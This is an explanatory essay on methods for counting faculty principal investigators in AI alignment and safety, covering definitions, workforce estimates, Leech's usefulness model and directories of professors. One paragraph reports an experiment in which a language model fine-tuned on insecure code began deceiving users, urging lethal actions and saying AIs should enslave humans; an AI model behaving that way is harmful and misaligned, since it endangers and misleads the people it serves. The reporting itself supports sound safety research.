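# Counting faculty principal investigators who work on AI alignment and safety

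## What a count of safety professors is for, and the terms it needs

AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI systems. AI alignment, which many writers treat as part of AI safety, is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. People do this work in companies, nonprofits, government institutes and universities. Those at universities mostly belong to research groups, each led by a principal investigator (PI) who holds the group's grants and is responsible for its research. PIs are usually faculty, meaning they hold a university post that lets them supervise doctoral students. Most of these posts are tenured (permanent) or tenure-track.

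No official body keeps a register of the faculty PIs who work on alignment and safety, so anyone counting them has to combine directories, grant lists and publication records. Two careful people can reach totals that differ several-fold, mainly because they disagree about which research counts as alignment or safety work.

### What a PI does that other researchers do not

Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers run most of the experiments in a university group. The PI admits students and supervises them until they graduate, applies for funding, hires, and decides what the group works on, often for years at a time. An engineer at an AI company may well do more for safety in a given year than most professors, but usually cannot take on a doctoral student or hold a government research grant.

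A count of researchers therefore measures labour, while a count of PIs measures something closer to the number of places where new researchers can train. The two counts differ widely. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) gives a number of researchers for each organisation then doing technical safety research. Three rows are named after professors: Sam Bowman with 8 researchers, Jacob Steinhardt with 8 and David Krueger with 7, for a total of 23 researchers and three PIs. All the university groups in the table account for 68 of its 277 researchers, and at the same ratio they would have had about nine PIs. That figure is not an estimate for the whole field, because another 80 researchers fall under "Other", and some of those were students whose supervisors the table does not name.

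PIs can be harder to count at a university centre. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Our People* page lists three faculty directors, an executive director, a research communications lead, an industry partnerships director and affiliated faculty. The person counting needs a rule to decide whether the centre has three PIs or three plus the affiliates.

Workforce estimates usually use full-time equivalents (FTEs), in which two half-time researchers count as one. This unit suits professors poorly. A professor who spends a quarter of her working time on alignment adds only 0.25 to an FTE total, even though she may supervise three students who work on nothing else. A count of principal investigators either includes her as one person or leaves her out, so it needs a threshold for how much alignment work qualifies.

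Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, named senior people as one of the big advantages of universities, because the specialist safety organisations of the time seemed short of people who could guide and train juniors. A commenter on the post disputed how much this was worth. Their impression was that most people doing safety research in universities had advisers without very smart thoughts on long-term alignment. The complaint matters to anyone who plans doctorates from a list of professors, because a professor can be qualified to supervise without having anything to teach about alignment.

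### What people want the number for

Most people who have counted AI safety researchers wanted to judge neglectedness, meaning how little effort a problem gets for its size. McAleese reasons that the value of extra work in an area is proportional to how neglected the area is. A rough number is enough for this purpose. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, raised its estimate from 300 full-time equivalents to 400. In *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*, Hilton (2023) explained that the work had taken about two days and that more of it would hardly help, since the field is highly neglected at either number.

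Professors make it harder to judge how neglected the field is, because so many of them work in related fields. Leech put the number of academic computer scientists working on AI at 84,000 to 103,000. If one in a hundred did work that also helped with alignment, that would be at least 840 people, compared with the roughly 110 researchers Leech found in a review of the specialist literature for 2019. Leech concluded that the field was less neglected than it looked, though probably still neglected enough to keep its priority. A commenter replied that, by the same reasoning, animal welfare isn't neglected because universities employ so many people who study animals. That is a fair objection to measuring effort by counting professors in related fields. It has less force when the question is who could supervise a thesis, since a specialist in a related field can probably move to alignment faster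 than a newcomer can become a professor.

The number of safety professors currently matters most for supervision. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of posts and documents on hiring, describes a field with many juniors and few people to guide them. Research fellowships, the training programmes through which most researchers now enter the field, were on course to produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, and many of these programmes accepted under 3% of applicants. Meanwhile, organisations struggled to find senior researchers who could mentor, so they selected the few juniors who could work without much supervision. The review's author admits that the sources are patchy, and the 3% figure comes from the author's own unpublished research. Still, interviews with hiring managers and separate research by BlueDot, a training organisation, point to the same shortage.

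Some invented but plausible arithmetic shows what a PI count would add. Suppose a professor takes on one or two new doctoral students a year. A hundred PIs could then admit 100 to 200 students, and five hundred could admit 500 to 1,000. With a hundred PIs, universities are a narrow door for that many fellows; with five hundred, a fairly wide one. (Professors are not the only possible mentors, of course. The review also finds a shortage of research managers, who need not be great researchers themselves.)

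A funder can use the same calculation. If the existing PIs have room for more students but no money for them, the cheap remedy is to pay for the students. If the PIs have no room, a funder would do better to pay for new faculty posts. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, already offers the first kind of support, funding for graduate students and postdocs, to professors on its community page. Only a few dozen people worldwide make grants in AI safety, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, and with so much work each, they will tend to rely on whatever list of professors is available.

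Applicants need names more than a total. The Future of Life Institute sends candidates for its Vitalik Buterin fellowships, which support doctoral and postdoctoral researchers, to the same page to find a faculty mentor. 80,000 Hours' *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety* lists professors with their universities and research areas, including Ellie Pavlick at Brown, Jacob Andreas at MIT and David Bau at Northeastern. Whoever compiles such a list has reason to include professors with only a side interest in safety, because an applicant who writes to one loses only an afternoon, while an applicant who never hears of the right supervisor may end up in another field. A count based on the list would include those professors too.

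Publishing a count can also do some harm. A commenter on Hilton's estimate objected that singling out people who work "directly" on existential risk fosters an us-against-them attitude. The commenter wrote that some of the people left out do technically indistinguishable work, and that the field should welcome their growing concern rather than exclude them.

### Narrow and broad definitions

Which professors count depends on what "safety" means. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) set out a very wide account, on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce the harms that AI systems cause. They then argue that this account is in tension with how researchers and organisations in the field think and talk. McAleese, for example, uses "AI safety" to mean work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI (the risk of human extinction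 or something about as bad and as permanent), which mostly excludes research on AI bias or the safety of self-driving cars.

A count can use either a narrow or a broad definition of AI safety, as long as it uses the same one throughout. The narrow definition includes only work on misalignment, misuse or loss of control of highly capable AI. Misalignment means that a system pursues something its designers or users did not intend. The broad definition also includes work on robustness, explainability, fairness and similar topics for any AI system.

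Specialists disagree about what "alignment" means. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* lists half a dozen definitions published between 2002 and 2022. Under some, a system is aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants, and under others, if it acts in the interests of humans. 80,000 Hours largely avoids the term for that reason. The same article describes an experiment that would count as alignment research under almost any of these definitions. Researchers further trained a language model on computer code with security holes. The model then began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code. It told users to do things that would kill them, deceived them, and declared that AIs should enslave humans. Nobody had asked for any of this, and the puzzle is why such narrow training changed the model's behavior so widely.

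Robustness is whether a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual, noisy or hostile. A standard project is adversarial training, in which researchers search for tiny changes to an image that make a program mislabel it, then train the program on the altered images until it mislabels such images less often. Leech dates adversarial training to 2015 and lists it among academia's contributions.

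Interpretability research studies how a model produces its outputs, often by examining its internals. In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues looked for where a language model stores a fact, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. They scrambled the model's internal signals for the tower's name, restored them piece by piece, and noted which pieces brought back the right answer. A small edit at that location made the model write as though the tower were in Rome.

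Fairness research deals with unequal or discriminatory effects of AI systems on people and groups. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs had error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

The insecure-code experiment counts as safety work under both definitions, while the gender-guessing test counts only under the broad one. The image-robustness and Eiffel Tower work may or may not count under the narrow definition, depending on whether the person applying it considers what the method could do for highly capable systems or what the researchers had in mind. Many professors work on borderline projects like these, so totals vary a lot with the definition.

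### The headline workforce figures

Writing about the size of the field often cites three estimates. *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence* (Wiblin 2017), published by 80,000 Hours, reported an estimate of fewer than 100 people worldwide working on how to make AI safe. By September 2022 McAleese had estimated about 400, with 300 doing technical research and 100 working on governance, policy and similar areas. A few months later Hilton also estimated about 400, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000. Hilton's figure only partly corroborates McAleese's, because it combines three estimates, one of which is McAleese's.

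The third number, from a 2025 analysis, is about 1,100. Zershaaneh Qureshi cites it in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (80,000 Hours, February 2026) as a likely undercount, because it covers only organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety. Qureshi's own estimate is that "a few thousand people" focus on the most important risks. For comparison, the Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, employs 3,000 to 4,000 people.

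The estimates rise fourfold in five years and then nearly threefold in three. Part of that rise is real, and part comes from longer lists and changed methods. McAleese collected other people's estimates of full-time technical researchers, which were about 50 for 2020, fewer than 100 for 2021, and between 100 and 200 for 2022, all below McAleese's own 300. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours put the 2022 number at about 100, up from about 30 in 2017. Todd's 2022 figure is roughly the same as the upper limit Wiblin gave five years earlier. When 80,000 Hours raised its estimate from 300 to 400 in December 2022, Hilton noted that the change reflected a better estimate, not a notable change in the number of researchers.

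These figures combine professors with other staff, down to newly hired research engineers, in a single total. Estimates built from safety-branded organisations include a professor only if the professor's group carries the label, and many university groups don't. Dividing the totals by a typical group size wouldn't give the number of professors either, because most of the people counted don't work under one. No published count of faculty PIs in alignment and safety turned up for any year, on a narrow definition or a broad one. The closest sources are lists for applicants, which name people but don't count the field.

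### The steps of a count

Counting faculty PIs requires six steps. Their order matters because people who collect names before writing the rules tend to adjust the rules to fit the names.

1. Set the rules. Write down who is a PI, which work qualifies, and how much of a professor's research it must make up.
2. Collect names from several kinds of source. A directory misses professors who never signed up, a grant list misses those with other funding, and a search of publications brings in people who wrote a single paper on the subject.
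3. Decide the borderline cases by the written rules, and keep a note of each decision so that someone else can reverse it.
4. Merge the lists. Remove the duplicates, which include professors who have changed university, and estimate how many people all the lists miss.
5. Date the result. Professors take leave, move to companies and change subject, so a total without a date is of little use to anyone measuring growth.
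6. Report a range, with the narrow and broad totals given separately and the uncertainty in each.

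## Setting the rules: who is a principal investigator and what work counts

A count starts with two rules, one for who is a principal investigator and one for which work counts as AI alignment and safety. The first rule is easier to write and changes the total less.

### Who is a principal investigator

A person's job title usually shows whether they are a principal investigator. In the definition guide to its annual survey of university computing departments, the Computing Research Association (CRA, 2025) describes tenured and tenure-track professors as people who spend 40–60% of their time on research, apply for grants and advise graduate researchers. Universities expect them to lead funded projects. Teaching professors spend 60–80% of their time teaching and usually don't need to win grants, so a count can leave them out with few errors.

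Research professors are harder to classify. They spend 60–80% of their time on research and are also expected to lead projects, but they typically work on one-year contracts, often funded by outside grants, and not every university lets them supervise a doctoral student alone. The guide's summary table puts them in the same column as postdocs, although its text says postdocs train under a senior faculty member and "are not faculty". Relying on that column would mean counting every postdoc as a PI.

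CRA's *Faculty Demographics* shows how much a count of researchers depends on which jobs are included. The departments that answered in 2025 reported 4,791 assistant, associate and full professors. Adding the 287 non-tenure-track researchers raises the count by 6%. Adding the 532 postdocs as well brings it to 17% above the professors alone, and also including all the teaching staff brings it to 7,478, or 56% above. These people work on every branch of computing, so the percentages for safety could differ. CRA's *Taulbee Survey 2025* explains that until 2025 departments sorted their staff by job label without formal definitions, so comparisons with earlier years need some care.

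A rule based on job titles works badly for people who lead groups at research institutes, such as the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, since many of them have no tenure-track post. The test used in the Research Excellence Framework, the UK's national assessment of university research, suits them better. For the 2021 round, REF (2019) defined an independent researcher as someone whose job is to do self-directed research rather than carry out another person's programme. Most postdocs on other people's grants fail that test, unless they have significant input into the design of the research or lead a substantial part of it. The *Briefing on REF 2021 and request for information from HE branches* from UCU, a lecturers' union, mentions two signs of independence that an outsider can check: being principal or co-investigator on a funded project, and leading a research group.

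Independence alone doesn't show that someone can take on a doctoral student. The website CSRankings, which ranks computer science departments by their papers at top conferences, makes this a requirement. According to its *FAQ*, the database is open to full-time, tenure-track faculty who can be the sole adviser of a doctoral student in computer science, whatever their home department. "Full-time" means an appointment of at least 75% for the whole academic year. The restriction to computer science is a drawback for counting safety researchers because it excludes most philosophers and lawyers, including Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, the Rutgers philosopher who co-wrote the definition of AI safety discussed below.

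Emeritus professors, who have retired but keep a title, sometimes still supervise. The US National Research Council had a sensible rule for them in its assessment of doctoral programmes. According to UNC Graduate School's *A Data Based Assessment of Research Doctorate Programs*, the council listed them only if they had chaired a dissertation committee or taught a doctoral course within the previous three years.

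The title "adjunct" covers two groups. Some adjuncts have their main job elsewhere, often at a company, and teach a course or are affiliated in name only. Others are professors in another department, such as electrical engineering, whose second, unpaid title in computer science lets them supervise students there. CSRankings accepts the second group. Academic Analytics, a company that compiles data on faculty research, excludes adjunct, visiting and emeritus titles unless the university expects everyone who holds them to do scholarly work or lead doctoral committees.

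A count needs a rule for professors on leave at AI companies. Under its *Medical Faculty Definition (Medical Insight)*, Academic Analytics keeps people on sabbatical or unpaid leave in its medical database if their university expects them back. The 75% rule at CSRankings, read literally, would drop a professor who is away all year. A count of research groups should probably include these professors, but someone advising applicants for next autumn should ask each professor whether they are taking students.

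People with two posts can appear on a list twice. According to the glossary from St Mary's University (2019), the British assessment accepts contracts of at least 0.2 of full time, so one professor could in principle meet that condition at five universities, whereas a 75% minimum would limit her to one. Counting people rather than posts avoids the duplication, and a separate column can record the second university.

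The table applies two rules to an invented list of 100 entries. The strict rule counts only current tenure-track professors. The functional rule counts anyone who directs a group and can be the sole supervisor of a doctoral student, whatever their title.

| Kind of entry | Entries | Strict rule | Functional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenure-track professors in post | 62 | 62 | 62 |
| Research professors | 5 | 0 | 3 |
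| Group leaders at institutes | 9 | 0 | 7 |
| Emeriti | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Adjuncts with a main job elsewhere | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Professors on leave at companies | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| Second entries for the same person | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 62 | 79 |

The functional rule gives 27% more PIs than the strict one. It also fits the purpose of the count better, because it is based on who can train new researchers. It takes more work to apply, because a professor's title is on their web page, but checking whether someone has the right to supervise alone may take an email.

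### Heads, hours or shares

A count of safety PIs also needs a rule for how much safety work a PI must do to be included. For example, suppose five hypothetical professors devote 100%, 60%, 40%, 20% and 5% of their research to safety. Counting everyone who does any safety work gives five safety PIs. Requiring at least a quarter of their research to be on safety gives three, and requiring at least half gives two.

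The shares of their research that the five professors devote to safety add up to 2.25, but professors spend only about half their working time on research, so together the five supply about 1.1 FTE of safety research. Even a professor who studies only alignment counts as roughly half an FTE. Anyone who treats the academic part of a field-wide FTE total as a number of professors will therefore count far too few.

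A minimum share is the best of these measures for PIs, though it treats large groups unfairly. With a threshold of 25%, a professor with five of 30 people working on alignment fails at 17%, while a new assistant professor whose only student works on alignment passes at 100%. One fix is to count professors if at least a quarter of their group's work is on safety or if they have at least two doctoral students on safety topics.

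A single paper can also change a professor's share substantially when she has published few. If she published four papers in three years and one was on safety, her share is exactly a quarter, and one more paper on any other topic would put her below the threshold. Recording the estimated share for every name is better than recording only yes or no, because readers who prefer another threshold can then apply it without starting again.

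### Three rules for the work

Research can be classed as safety research by its purpose, its content or its usefulness. If the criterion is purpose, the researcher must aim to reduce harm from AI or, in the narrow version, catastrophic harm. If it is content, the topic must be on a list the counter drew up beforehand. If it is usefulness, the work must help with safety, whatever its author intended.

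Purpose is a useful criterion when the count is for people seeking a supervisor, because experiments seldom go as planned and what a professor cares about will decide where the project goes next. But purposes are hard to observe. Some professors worry about catastrophic risk but keep it out of their papers, so they are wrongly left out (false negatives). Others add a paragraph on safety because a funder asked for it, and they may be wrongly counted (false positives). A count can also miss whole institutions this way. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* cites the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which at the time worked on many relevant topics but, according to Leech, never mentioned alignment or artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can.

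A content rule requires no guesses about motives. Two people with the same list of topics will agree on most papers, and a computer program can too, which is why publication counts such as the Emerging Technology Observatory's rely on content. But one topic name covers very different work. A commenter on Leech's post was putting AI models into hospital radiology clinics, and had to build further models to spot unusual images and check that the scan showed the right body part. Anomaly detection is on most lists of safety topics, and this work protects patients. Whether it is safety research is less clear, since the commenter's own point was that every company trying to deploy such systems has to solve problems like these anyway. Lists also go out of date, and one from 2016 would have had no entry for jailbreaks, the prompts people use to get a chatbot to ignore its restrictions.

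The best argument for usefulness is that a good method works no matter why someone invented it. Leech's examples from universities include inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers the goals behind the behaviour it observes. Alignment researchers adopted it as a model of how a machine might learn what people value. Yet usefulness is the hardest of the three to judge, because it depends on what future AI systems will look like. Leech concedes that the relevance of mainstream work falls to nearly zero if the safety problems of today's systems turn out to have little to do with those of AGI. A usefulness rule also tends to produce an estimate of the percentage of computer science that helps, rather than a list of researchers an applicant could contact.

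The practical way to compile a list of named professors is to search by the content of their work and then check its purpose, using group web pages, grant summaries and the research questions in their papers. Checking purpose matters most for a narrow count. The usefulness of the work is better left to a separate estimate of how much neighbouring fields contribute.

### Harding and Kirk-Giannini's case for the wide purpose rule

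Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend the widest form of a purpose rule, which counts any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They call it the Safety Conception. They think many researchers would accept it if asked but draw the line elsewhere in practice. In philosophers' terms, the Safety Conception would be these researchers' manifest concept (the one they believe they use) but not their operative concept (the one that guides their decisions).

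They find two habits that conflict with the Safety Conception. One is to treat safety as mainly about catastrophes from future systems. The stated reason for the Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, is that powerful misaligned AI may endanger civilisation. A well-known 2021 paper by researchers at Berkeley, Google and OpenAI emphasises long-term and "long-tail" risks in its definition of the field. Treating safety this way makes work on bias, privacy or misinformation marginal.

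The other habit is to treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards in engineered systems, estimates their likelihood and recommends ways to reduce them. This fits research on robustness well enough, but it leaves out work that isn't engineering, such as philosophical arguments about whether intelligent agents would tend to seek power, and proposals to license AI models according to the computing power used in training.

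Harding and Kirk-Giannini then ask which concept would be best to have. They judge each candidate by how well it explains why the field's typical projects belong together and how well it helps to reduce harm.

On the first point, they argue that most technical safety research consists of experiments on present models and has no deep connection to catastrophe. Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text they learned from, and a definition that separates the two hides this common cause. Narrowing the concept would lose such connections, but widening it to include projects that don't aim to reduce harm would leave the collection without a common purpose.

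On the second, they compare imagined research communities. In one, funders and governments choose projects and experts purely by how much harm they can be expected to prevent. The others first restrict themselves to future catastrophes or to engineering methods, and so pass over some projects that would have prevented more harm. The restriction to catastrophes also leads to gatekeeping. Two papers might report much the same experiments on a present-day model, but only the one that connects its results to future systems would count. The people who make that connection will mostly be those who already believe in it. Sorting papers by stated purpose runs into the same problem.

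The comparison favors the unrestricted community because Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that it ranks projects by expected harm reduction, so a community with an added restriction can at best match it. Real funders can't observe expected harm reduction and work by rough rules. If committees tend to undervalue unlikely but enormous harms, a fund reserved for those harms might prevent more harm in total than open competition would. Harding and Kirk-Giannini address a related worry, that their concept would leave research on catastrophes underfunded. They answer that such research would lose only its automatic priority and would still win wherever it has more merit. They suspect that it often won't win, but many people in the field would dispute that.

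The Safety Conception excludes some work in AI ethics, so a broad count that included every professor of AI ethics would be wider than the definition. It excludes research on who may legitimately hold power over AI and work on AI that helps people flourish. It may also exclude research on algorithmic recourse, which tells a person refused a loan, for example, what would have changed the decision, because the aim is to give that person an explanation or a way to challenge the decision. Some fairness research may be excluded too, since its purpose may be justice for people already harmed.

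Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend that both kinds of research appear in the same venues, that AI companies not keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that funders consider projects that never mention catastrophe. This advice is about how a field should organise itself, so someone counting researchers can accept it and still publish a narrow total, provided the total is labelled "catastrophic risk" and not presented as covering all of AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would object to treating catastrophic risk as a separate discipline, whatever it is called, but a count made for one purpose hardly does that. Their strongest point against a narrow count is that lists influence who gets invited to advise governments, so a narrow list that circulates as *the* list of safety professors could do the damage they describe.

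### Leech's model, or usefulness in numbers

Leech's 2020 model is the fullest attempt to put numbers on the usefulness rule. It starts from 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI and multiplies by the share of their work that helps with the control of AGI:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- C is the share of AI work that goes into capabilities, that is, into making systems able to do more.
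- S is the share that goes into short-term safety, the safety of existing systems.
- CS is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety.
- SL is the share of short-term safety work that overlaps with long-term safety, the problem of controlling AGI.

The first term covers capabilities research that happens to bear on the safety of present systems and, through that, on AGI. The second covers research that was about the safety of present systems from the start. SL is a factor in both terms, so the result is proportional to it. Leech admits that none of the four values is obvious.

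Suppose, using illustrative values that are not Leech's, that C is 85%, S is 5%, CS is 5% and SL is 10%. The first term is 0.85 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.00425 and the second is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so the relevant share is 0.925%. Multiplying that share by 93,500 academics, the middle of Leech's range, gives about 865 people's worth of work.

Leech then assumes that a unit of adjacent work is 80% less effective than a unit of work aimed explicitly at AGI. This discount reduces the 865 to 173, which is still more than the roughly 110 specialist researchers Leech had found for 2019. Only SL varies in the next table.

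| SL | Relevant share | People's worth of work | After the 80% discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.185% | 173 | 35 |
| 10% | 0.925% | 865 | 173 |
| 30% | 2.775% | 2,595 | 519 |

Universities contribute about a third as much effort as the specialists if SL is 2%, and nearly five times as much if it is 30%. Reasonable people could hold either value. The choice changes the estimate of universities' contribution fifteenfold, while the full uncertainty in the number of academics changes it by less than a quarter.

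None of these figures counts professors. The relevant share is a share of work, so 865 could mean 865 people who do nothing else or 8,650 who each spend a tenth of their time on relevant work. The discounted figure is even further from a headcount because it measures output in units of a specialist's work. Leech meant the model as a lower bound on the academic contribution, and it leaves out industry, the social sciences and the best-known university safety centres.

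Most of the critics in the comments accepted the structure but disputed the discount. Buck, a commenter, gave about a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right about the relative contributions, but thought that alignment probably needs very focused attention and that people trying to do something else will seldom help with its core problems. Buck guessed that the specialists did something like 70% of the work, weighted by value, and said that this implied a discount well above 80%. With the illustrative numbers, the discount is about 95%. If 110 specialists produce 70% of the value, academia's 30% equals the output of about 47 specialists, compared with 865 before the discount.

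Another commenter asked how much less useful research becomes when its author has never heard of existential risk from AI, and said that a loss of anywhere from 10% to 98% would not be surprising. In the example above, a 10% loss would leave 778 units of work and a 98% loss would leave 17. The commenter concluded that giving more academics the right reasons for what they already study might bring large gains.

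Another objection was that a model that credits only the safety side of each project will overrate academic AI research. One commenter argued that most of this research is neutral or favours capabilities, whereas nearly all specialist work advances safety more than capabilities.

Buck pointed out that Leech's evidence for a high academic output was thin. Leech had listed nine useful contributions from about two decades of academic work, then named two recent ones by specialists that seemed more significant than any of the nine. Leech replied that the nine were just the examples that were readily available. In a later summary of the discussion, Leech concluded that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound."

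Leech's model shows that academia's contribution could be large, though the confidence interval was very wide. The critics are probably right that the discount should be above 80% for the core problems of alignment. Neither side had a measure of productivity that could settle this, and Leech said that any such measure would improve the model. The discount matters less for a count of possible supervisors, because they can change subject.

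### How 80,000 Hours reused the model

The 80,000 Hours estimate of 400 FTE is based partly on this model, but Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, set narrower rules. The estimate includes researchers, engineers and other staff who work directly on technical safety, strategy or governance. It excludes people still training for such work, engineers who build AI systems that safety researchers happen to use, and all indirect work, including research on other harms from AI, even if that research might also reduce existential risk.

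Hilton made the estimate in three ways. The first was to go through the organisations in AI Watch, a database of people and groups in the field, and the second was to adjust McAleese's list of organisations. The third was to take Leech's model, change the share of academic work counted as relevant to fit the narrower rules, and add a related estimate for academics outside computer science. The table gives the mean of each estimate, with its 90% interval in brackets.

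| Method | Technical safety (FTE) | Governance and strategy (FTE) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch | 196 (76–536) | 151 (51–359) |
| Adapted Leech model | 580 (125–1,848) | 100 (48–268) |
| Adjusted McAleese list | 267 (110–552) | 81 (36–193) |

Hilton combined the three methods' estimates with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the cube root, so one high value raises the result less than it would in an ordinary average. This gives about 312 for technical work and 107 for governance, a total of 419, which rounds to the published 400. Without the adapted Leech model, the technical figure would be about 229, so including this usefulness model raised it by more than a third, even though the model had been trimmed to exclude indirect work. The model also has the widest interval of the three, with an upper end nearly fifteen times the lower.

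More recent figures from the same circle still depend heavily on which work is counted. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* gives the number of people working on AI alignment and control as "probably around 1,000". Asked how many people work on the various risks from AI, Todd was fairly confident that "thousands rather than tens of thousands" work on misalignment, and added that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates that remain unpublished. Neither figure comes with counting rules that a reader could check.

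The 2025 total of about 1,100 covers only safety-branded organisations, which affects robustness research in particular. According to a reply in the comments on *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025), the technical organisations in the count work mostly on empirical topics, including jailbreaks and robustness. The total excludes the same work when it is done in an ordinary computer science department.

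## Counting from directories and self-declared membership

The quickest way to collect names is to start from existing lists. Professors add themselves to some of these lists, by applying for membership or tagging their own profiles. Other people compile the rest, often without asking the professors they include. Lists that professors join leave out those who dislike the label or have never heard of the list. Compiled lists can include these professors, but they leave out anyone whose work the compiler doesn't know.

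### A list that professors join

The Future of Life Institute's public *AI Existential Safety Community* page lists faculty and other researchers in separate sections. The faculty section had 34 names in April 2024 and now has 64. All 34 earlier members are still listed, but one appears under a different first name, so a program comparing exact names would count that person as one departure and one arrival. The page is undated, so anyone who uses it should save a dated copy.

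Some of the 30 additions already belonged to the community. Fazl Barez, a senior researcher at Oxford, appeared on the page in April 2024 as an "AI researcher" and has since moved to the faculty section. Zhijing Jin, an assistant professor at Toronto, won one of the institute's doctoral fellowships in 2022, and fellows automatically become members.

The heading "Faculty members" also covers more jobs than a rule for principal investigators would. Of the 64 people, 54 have an ordinary professor's title (28 assistant, 8 associate and 18 full professors). Three are research professors, one is a visiting professor, and three give a university but no title. The other three are Barez; Vincent Fortuin, who leads a research group at Helmholtz AI and TU Munich; and Michael Hippke, a lecturer at Sonneberg Observatory. The strict rule from the previous section would keep about 54, depending on the three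 missing titles. The functional rule would probably add Fortuin and some of the research professors.

Some entries are out of date. The page lists David Krueger at Cambridge, but the staff page of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre at Berkeley, lists Krueger at the University of Montreal. Samuel Bowman is listed as an assistant professor at New York University, but Bowman's alignment group there closed in 2024, according to *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*. Members have little reason to tell the institute when they change jobs or subjects. None of the 34 has left the list since April 2024, so it is probably safest to assume that names are rarely removed.

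Professors apply to join, and the Future of Life Institute reviews applications in three rounds a year. The call is for AI researchers interested in making sure that AGI, if it is ever built, is safe and beneficial. It sets no minimum share of research time. Successful applicants get a public profile, invitations to events and up to $3,000 a year for travel. The institute also advertises "free students & postdocs" for professors.

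### What attracts professors and what puts them off

A student with outside funding is valuable to a professor. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, a fellow receives tuition and fees for five years, a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the US, UK and Canada, and a $10,000 research fund. That comes to $210,000 before tuition, none of which the supervisor has to raise. Postdoctoral applicants need a mentor, typically a professor, who commits in writing to support their work on existential safety, according to Harvard's notice of the fellowship. A professor whose own research lies elsewhere could reasonably join in the hope of getting a funded student. Under a minimum-share rule, she wouldn't count until the student arrived and began work.

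It is unknown how many members joined for the money, but their chances of getting any were modest. The Future of Life Institute names 15 doctoral fellows in the classes of 2022 to 2025. Eight were in the first class and only two in each of the last two, and six of the 15 were at Berkeley. But applying takes a professor little effort, so even a small chance might be enough. The incentive has now weakened, because the institute announced in its *Fellowships* overview that it would take no applications in the autumn of 2026 while it reconsiders the programme, and it gave no date for a return. If funding was the main attraction, fewer faculty should join during the pause, and comparing two copies of the membership page saved a year apart would show whether that happened.

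The word "existential" has the opposite effect. The institute's definition covers research on how AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and technical work that could reduce that risk to extremely low levels. It includes interpretability research only to the extent that it helps people judge whether a system could behave catastrophically in future. Work on preventing collisions between autonomous vehicles doesn't automatically qualify, nor does work on stopping programs that predict reoffending from discriminating by race. The institute calls such work valuable but outside the fellowship's scope. Professors who work on robustness or fairness would probably conclude from this definition that the community isn't meant for them.

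The institute's politics may put off some other professors. It campaigns as well as funding research, and its community page links to a position statement that describes current frontier AI development as unsafe and unaccountable. Fellows must also agree to give away half their pay if they join a company such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI within two years of finishing. The pledge binds students, not their supervisors, but it might still deter a professor whose graduates usually go to those companies.

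Some prominent people are missing from the list, including Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who has publicly called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority, and David Bau, whose interpretability group at Northeastern is one of the larger university groups in the field. Everyone in the faculty section works in North America, Europe or Australia. This doesn't show that nobody in China leads such research, since a professor there may never have seen the page or may have good reasons not to join an American advocacy group's community.

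### Tags on Google Scholar

Google Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, lets researchers tag their profiles with their fields of interest. In 2022 McAleese found about 45 profiles tagged "AI governance", and by 2025 there were over 300.

Tags have some advantages over a membership list. No organisation has to approve them, they don't commit anyone to a view about extinction, and they include people in countries that the usual directories cover poorly. But a tag shows even less about a person's job than membership does. Doctoral students, lawyers and company employees can all choose "AI governance", and McAleese didn't sort the profiles by position, so neither figure is a count of faculty. The figures may also omit relevant faculty, such as a professor who has written about regulating algorithms for twenty years but tags her profile "administrative law".

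Some of the 300 will have entered the field since 2022, while others were already doing the same research and adopted the label once it had become common. The two totals don't distinguish between these groups. They also cover only governance, so a count of technical researchers would need separate searches for "AI safety", "AI alignment" and similar tags, with duplicates removed.

Of the 45 people in 2022, only about eight worked outside the organisations that McAleese had already listed, so the tag search added few new names. It might add more now that the tag is much more common. Reading the affiliation and a few titles on all 300 profiles, at two minutes each, would take about ten hours, which is reasonable for a list that picks up law and politics faculty.

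### A list compiled for applicants

The supervisor list from 80,000 Hours has 59 records but only 58 people, because one row is a link for sending feedback. An automatic count of rows would include it as a professor. The list sorts people by research area:

| Area | People |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 11 |
| Measuring and forecasting risks | 4 |
| Techniques for enhancing human feedback | 7 |
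| Truthful and honest AI | 13 |
| Machine-learning security | 4 |
| Multi-agent alignment | 2 |
| Other, or across several areas | 17 |

The table lists only one area for each person, so it can't be used to count everyone who does interpretability research. Some of the 17 people in the last row may also do it.

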